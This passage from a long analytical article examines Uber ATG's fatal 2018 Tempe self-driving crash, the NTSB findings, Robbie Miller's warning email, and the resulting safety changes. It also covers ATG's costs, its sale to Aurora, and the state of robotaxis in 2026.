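ATG also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warnings and automatic braking for pedestrians whenever its own system was driving. It did so because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands from the two systems.

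Volvo later simulated the crash with its automatic braking system on and no response from the driver. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the car missed her because braking gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

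In Volvo's simulation, its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than ATG's system had recognised the emergency. The larger difference between the two systems was that Volvo's was allowed to brake hard.

### The warning five days earlier

On 13 March, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at ATG, emailed its head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the safety driver or the technology had performed poorly. He urged ATG to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", according to Fortune (2018). The Information published the email that December.

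SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his claims that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that ATG "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that drivers had to take control every one to three miles and that ATG had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the pavement.

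Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with ATG's own records, which list 37 crashes and incidents but only two in which the test car hit something. Those records leave out manual driving, which Miller may have counted along with minor damage. His email still gave ATG's leaders a specific warning. He asked them to put a second person back in every car and shrink the fleet, and ATG could have done either quickly.

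Uber responded to the story by saying its team was focused on returning to the road safely, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. Miller had left the company the month of the crash.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said ATG contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It listed two further factors, which were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs (a blood test had found methamphetamine) and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

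The NTSB's separate list of findings includes the software's faults and the disabled Volvo braking as risks that ATG had failed to manage, but they are not named in this ranking.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a concurring statement. He also accused ATG of complacency, arguing that it had dropped the second person in each car because testing was going so well. That overstates how well testing was going, since ATG's cars were missing their target for miles between interventions and Miller was complaining about how often drivers had to take control.

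The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. Both the reports and the guidance behind them were voluntary at the time. The NTSB asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Finally, it asked ATG to finish setting up a formal safety management system. ATG expected that to take four to five years, but Uber sold ATG to Aurora in 2020, before that time was up.

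### What ATG changed

Before ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed. The system could also now predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. ATG removed the one-second suppression of braking, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash and raised the limit on braking build-up from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on the conflict between the two systems' braking commands, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

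ATG put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, ATG had planned some of the technical changes before the crash, but the report doesn't specify which ones.

At the NTSB's request, ATG ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. In this simulation, the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that a software change could have prevented the crash, but weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because ATG's engineers already knew the test case in detail.

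### The criminal cases and the dispute over blame

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest and passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutors wrote that they had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, said that the decision did not exonerate Uber (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

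On 15 September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce her felony conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. At the hearing the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, answered that a crash had been only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car alone, according to Newsday.

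Since the charge, critics had objected that prosecutors were pursuing only the person at the wheel, not her employer or the designers of the car and road (Streetsblog NYC's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020)). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her position. Her job was to watch the road, and a driver doing so would have had two to four seconds to react, though nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

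A better objection comes from Visual Expert, a site on human perception and accidents, which argues that the NTSB explained at length why people supervise automation badly and then contradicted its own analysis by naming Vasquez as the cause. The contradiction is only partial, because complacency explains a wandering gaze better than it explains streaming a television show at work. The NTSB also states that it does not assign blame or legal liability. Still, ranking Vasquez above ATG as a cause makes ATG's role look smaller than it was. Vasquez was responsible for looking away, but ATG had created the conditions in which one driver's inattention was enough to kill someone. It knew that drivers used their phones, but it rarely checked on them and had removed the second person from the car. Its software also depended on the remaining driver in exactly the emergencies it handled worst.

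### Did deadline pressure cause the crash?

The claim that pressure to log miles contributed to the crash comes mainly from former employees and reporters, and the NTSB did not make that finding. Barentine, a former employee, told Wired that ATG's mileage goals were "pretty purposely outrageous", and other employees remembered leaders telling them to "crush miles" throughout 2017. By late that year Uber said its cars were driving 84,000 miles a week. ATG was also reportedly aiming for a driverless service in Arizona by the end of 2018.

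There is fairly strong evidence that ATG switched to a single safety driver to expand testing faster, since it told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road. Wired also reports that busy schedules and the rapid increase in mileage left supervisors little time for video checks. The evidence that haste caused the technical faults is weaker. ATG had an engineering reason for turning off Volvo's automatic braking, and nobody has shown that it left jaywalkers out of the software to save time. But it resolved the conflict with Volvo's system within nine months of the crash, so it could probably have resolved it earlier if it had delayed testing on public roads.

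## The sale to Aurora and what followed

ATG returned to public roads on a very small scale on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. When the NTSB adopted its crash report in November 2019, ATG was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph, with two employees in each car. Before the crash, it had tested in five cities at up to 45 mph. Under the new rules, nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, and any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

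The loop limited both the danger and what ATG could learn, since one mile of slow road presents few unusual situations. ATG reported, for instance, that false alarms had not increased since engineers let the cars brake harder, but that result covered only speeds up to 25 mph. In May 2019, ATG estimated that it would not finish its new safety management system until 2023 or 2024, though Uber had once hoped to do without safety drivers by 2020.

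Uber was still paying for a much bigger programme than the loop required. ATG had built more than 250 self-driving cars by April 2019, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). ATG's staff grew from just over 1,000 at the time of the crash to about 1,200 at the end of 2020. In 2019 Uber bought 593 acres in Pennsylvania for a planned test track.

### The $7.25 billion valuation

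In the same year, outside investors paid $1 billion for about 14 percent of ATG. Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso put in $667 million, and SoftBank's Vision Fund put in $333 million. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion including the new money, according to *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), a notice from Debevoise & Plimpton, the law firm that represented Toyota.

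That price was a bet on a future market and is weak evidence of how well the cars drove. SoftBank already owned shares in Uber, which was about to go public, so a high valuation for ATG could also help that earlier investment. Toyota's investment is better evidence of outside confidence, because Toyota was also paying for joint work with ATG. Uber recorded $25 million of revenue from that work in the last quarter of 2019 alone.

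### What ATG cost

Uber reported research and development costs of $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, according to Carrier Management (2019). The total of $1.07 billion was less than Cruise spent, and some of it went to other projects, such as flying cars.

For later years, Uber published the quarterly loss of the division that contained ATG. The loss rose from $105 million in the last quarter of 2018 to $130 million a year later (Uber, 2020), then fell to $72 million in the last quarter of 2020. Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that ATG was using up roughly $500 million a year, which fits the 2019 figures.

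The published figures add up to about $2 billion in spending by the end of 2020. In September 2020, The Information put the total at around $2.5 billion over five years. The difference could come from spending in 2015, which the published figures don't cover, and from equipment and shares given to staff, which the quarterly losses leave out. The outside investors had contributed up to $1 billion of the money.

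The same article that claimed ATG's car could not drive half a mile without a problem also quoted a 1,500-word email that an ATG manager had sent to Khosrowshahi three weeks earlier. The manager wrote that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers" and that somebody had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us".

Half a mile between problems is less than the 0.8 miles between interventions that ATG recorded in March 2017, but this doesn't show that the car got worse, because a problem need not be serious enough for a person to take over. Even so, a car that had trouble on simple routes was not close to running without a safety driver. The manager was writing from inside a unit full of infighting, but The Information found that many people at Uber shared the manager's view that ATG was going to lose to its rivals.

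### The terms of the sale

On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, a start-up with about 600 employees, half as many as ATG. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led Google's self-driving team. Another founder, Drew Bagnell, was one of the Carnegie Mellon academics who joined ATG in 2015, and he had left to start Aurora. The sale closed in January 2021.

Uber received shares and no cash. It also invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal, which The Information called "not an ideal way to sell an asset". In return, Uber expected to own about 26 percent of Aurora, according to its filing on the deal, *Form 8-K* (2020). Uber, ATG's other investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would together own about 40 percent. Both percentages are "fully diluted", meaning they include shares Aurora might still have to issue, for example to staff with share options.

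Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board. Chapman and Hull reported that Uber would get a second seat for someone it had yet to name, but Aurora (2020) mentioned only Khosrowshahi in its announcement. Chapman and Hull also wrote that the deal guaranteed that Aurora's self-driving vehicles would launch on Uber's network, but the filing describes only an agreement to "collaborate" on launching them there.

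Neither company published a price. People familiar with the talks told Chapman and Hull that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. The following split is based on that valuation.

| Holder | Share of Aurora | Value if Aurora was worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | About 26% | $2.6 billion |
| ATG's other investors and transferring staff | About 14% | $1.4 billion |
| Aurora's other shareholders | About 60% | $6 billion |

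Uber received about $3.6 billion of Aurora shares for ATG, half of ATG's valuation the year before. Some accounts of the sale value ATG at $4 billion, the sum of the table's first two rows, but that figure includes the shares Uber bought for $400 million.

On paper, Uber nearly broke even. If ATG had cost $2.5 billion, the extra $400 million brought the total to $2.9 billion, while Uber's stake was worth $2.6 billion. Uber may even have made a gain, because outside investors had paid part of that total.

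This result depends on the $10 billion valuation, which is hard to trust. Investors had valued Aurora at a little over $3 billion in 2019, and the new figure implied that Aurora without ATG had roughly doubled in value to $6 billion. Uber was exchanging one private company for shares in another, so a generous valuation made both sides look better without costing either any cash. If Aurora's own business was still worth only $3 billion, its shareholders' 60 percent would imply a combined company worth $5 billion. Uber's stake would then be worth $1.3 billion, less than half of the $2.9 billion bill.

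### Why Uber sold

In the announcement, Khosrowshahi said that joining Aurora put ATG's team "in pole position" to deliver self-driving cars faster. But two months later, on Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), he emphasised to investors a series of deals, including sales of "non-core operations", meant to focus the company on rides and delivery. Kalanick, by contrast, had called self-driving technology existential in 2016.

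Uber's shareholders wanted the company to stop losing money. SoftBank and Benchmark, a venture capital firm, had spent months privately urging Khosrowshahi to reconsider the self-driving strategy, according to Chapman and Hull. SoftBank's view is especially significant because its fund had invested in ATG itself only the year before. ATG was due to run out of money by the end of 2021, the year Uber aimed to turn a profit. To keep ATG, Uber would have had to find new investors or fund it alone again.

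Uber was already pushing for profit before the pandemic. On 6 February 2020 Khosrowshahi told investors that "the era of growth at all costs is over". The pandemic then added to the financial pressure. In the last quarter of 2020, customers spent half as much on Uber rides as they had a year earlier, and Uber lost $6.8 billion over the year.

Uber could still afford ATG when it sold it. It ended 2020 with $6.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and ATG's division accounted for only about a sixth of its adjusted loss in the final quarter. Within weeks of completing the sale, Uber agreed to buy Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, for about $1.1 billion in stock and cash, which would have covered ATG's costs for two years. Uber was choosing delivery, where customers' spending had more than doubled in a year, over a business that had yet to carry a passenger without a safety driver.

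The Tempe crash delayed ATG's work but did not force the sale. Uber kept ATG for 33 months afterwards, and Toyota, Denso and SoftBank invested during that time. ATG lost nine months of testing on public roads, then spent most of another year on the loop. It would have had a long way to go even without the crash, because its cars were already missing their target for miles between interventions.

ATG's slow technical progress best explains the decision, because the financial pressure would have mattered much less if the cars had been nearly ready. Drivers' pay was the largest cost of a ride, so spending $500 million a year would have been reasonable if it soon eliminated that cost, but nobody could tell Uber's shareholders when that would happen. Chapman and Hull also noted that companies across the industry were finding that even basic self-driving vehicles would take much more time and money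 than expected.

Aurora gave a much more favourable account of ATG, saying that its staff had made "tremendous headway" that had "flown under the radar". But Aurora had reason to praise what it had just bought. It backed up the praise by giving ATG's owners and staff a large stake in the company, but it also got $400 million, hundreds of engineers and access to Uber's customers. So the size of the stake doesn't show how well ATG's cars drove.

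Uber could also enter the robotaxi business by offering rides in other companies' cars through its app. Kalanick had feared that whoever developed the technology first would take Uber's customers. Khosrowshahi was betting that the developers would need Uber to reach those customers. This helps explain why he felt able to sell ATG, but not why he wanted to, since Uber could have offered those rides and kept its own programme.

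### Aurora's trucks

Aurora planned to launch self-driving trucks before passenger cars. Long motorway journeys have fewer complications than city driving, and the company had expanded its testing to Texas that summer with such trips in mind. Uber had stopped developing its own trucks in July 2018. Under Aurora, ATG's engineers were to help with trucks first, although Aurora said it would also speed up its work on cars.

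Aurora's trucks eventually reached driverless service. In July 2025, four and a half years after the sale closed, Aurora announced that it had begun driverless operations at night and opened a terminal in Phoenix. In October it extended its driverless freight service from Fort Worth to El Paso, Texas. It is difficult to tell how much of this came from ATG, because Aurora already had its own driving system when it bought the unit.

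Uber's stake in Aurora also helped its accounts for a time. In the last quarter of 2021, Uber reported a net profit of $892 million, which included a pre-tax gain of $1.4 billion on its investments, mainly Aurora and Grab, a South-East Asian ride-hailing company. Without that gain, Uber would have made a loss. The gain was unrealised, meaning the shares had risen in value but Uber had not sold them.

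### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo went on to run driverless robotaxis on a large scale. In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Uber's ATG gave 30,000 rides in its first year, all with safety drivers.

Waymo's cars also seem to be in collisions much less often than ATG's were. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California from July to September 2026, or one for every 166,000 miles, and the state counts any contact. In his email before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller complained of one every 15,000 miles at ATG. The difference is more than tenfold, though the comparison is rough because Miller's count may have included manual driving.

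A taxi service without drivers still has some of the costs of one with drivers. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48 percent of their miles in California that summer without a passenger, up from 41 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or been preparing to serve new areas. Uber's drivers also cover some distance between passengers, but they pay for the fuel and the wear on the car, whereas the owner of a robotaxi fleet pays for every empty mile. Waymo's staff also had to help cars remotely 161,824 times in those three months, or about four times per hundred rides.

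Kalanick's fear of a rival with driverless cars now looks partly justified. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites an analysis by the data company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though the timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo caused the fall. Uber itself reported record cash flow in August 2026, so a competitor's lead in the technology has not destroyed the company as Kalanick predicted.

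Khosrowshahi's bet has also had mixed results. Waymo offers its robotaxis through Uber in Austin, where it has more than 300 cars, and in Atlanta, where it has more than 200. Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes, so these are Bloomberg's estimates, as reported by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. But Waymo doesn't depend on Uber in its three largest markets. It has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. About one in seven of the roughly 3,600 cars on Bloomberg's list is offered through Uber.

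Uber is now spending heavily on robotaxis again. In August 2026 it committed $10 billion to putting 120,000 of them into service in 15 cities, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026). Khosrowshahi argued that Uber's finances and more than 200 million customers would give it an advantage, according to Acento's *Uber se compromete a invertir US$10 mil millones* (2026), a Spanish version of a Financial Times report. The attraction is much the same as in 2016. Sarmento (2026), in *Uber quer investir 10 mil milhões para vencer a corrida dos robotáxis*, described the investment as a way to raise profit margins, because payments to drivers take up a large part of Uber's revenue.

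The commitment is four times what ATG reportedly cost, and works out at about $83,000 per vehicle. It also covers more vehicles than the most ambitious Rubicon scenario, which had 75,000 in 13 cities. To carry it out, Uber would need about 33 times as many robotaxis as Waymo had on American roads in September 2026.
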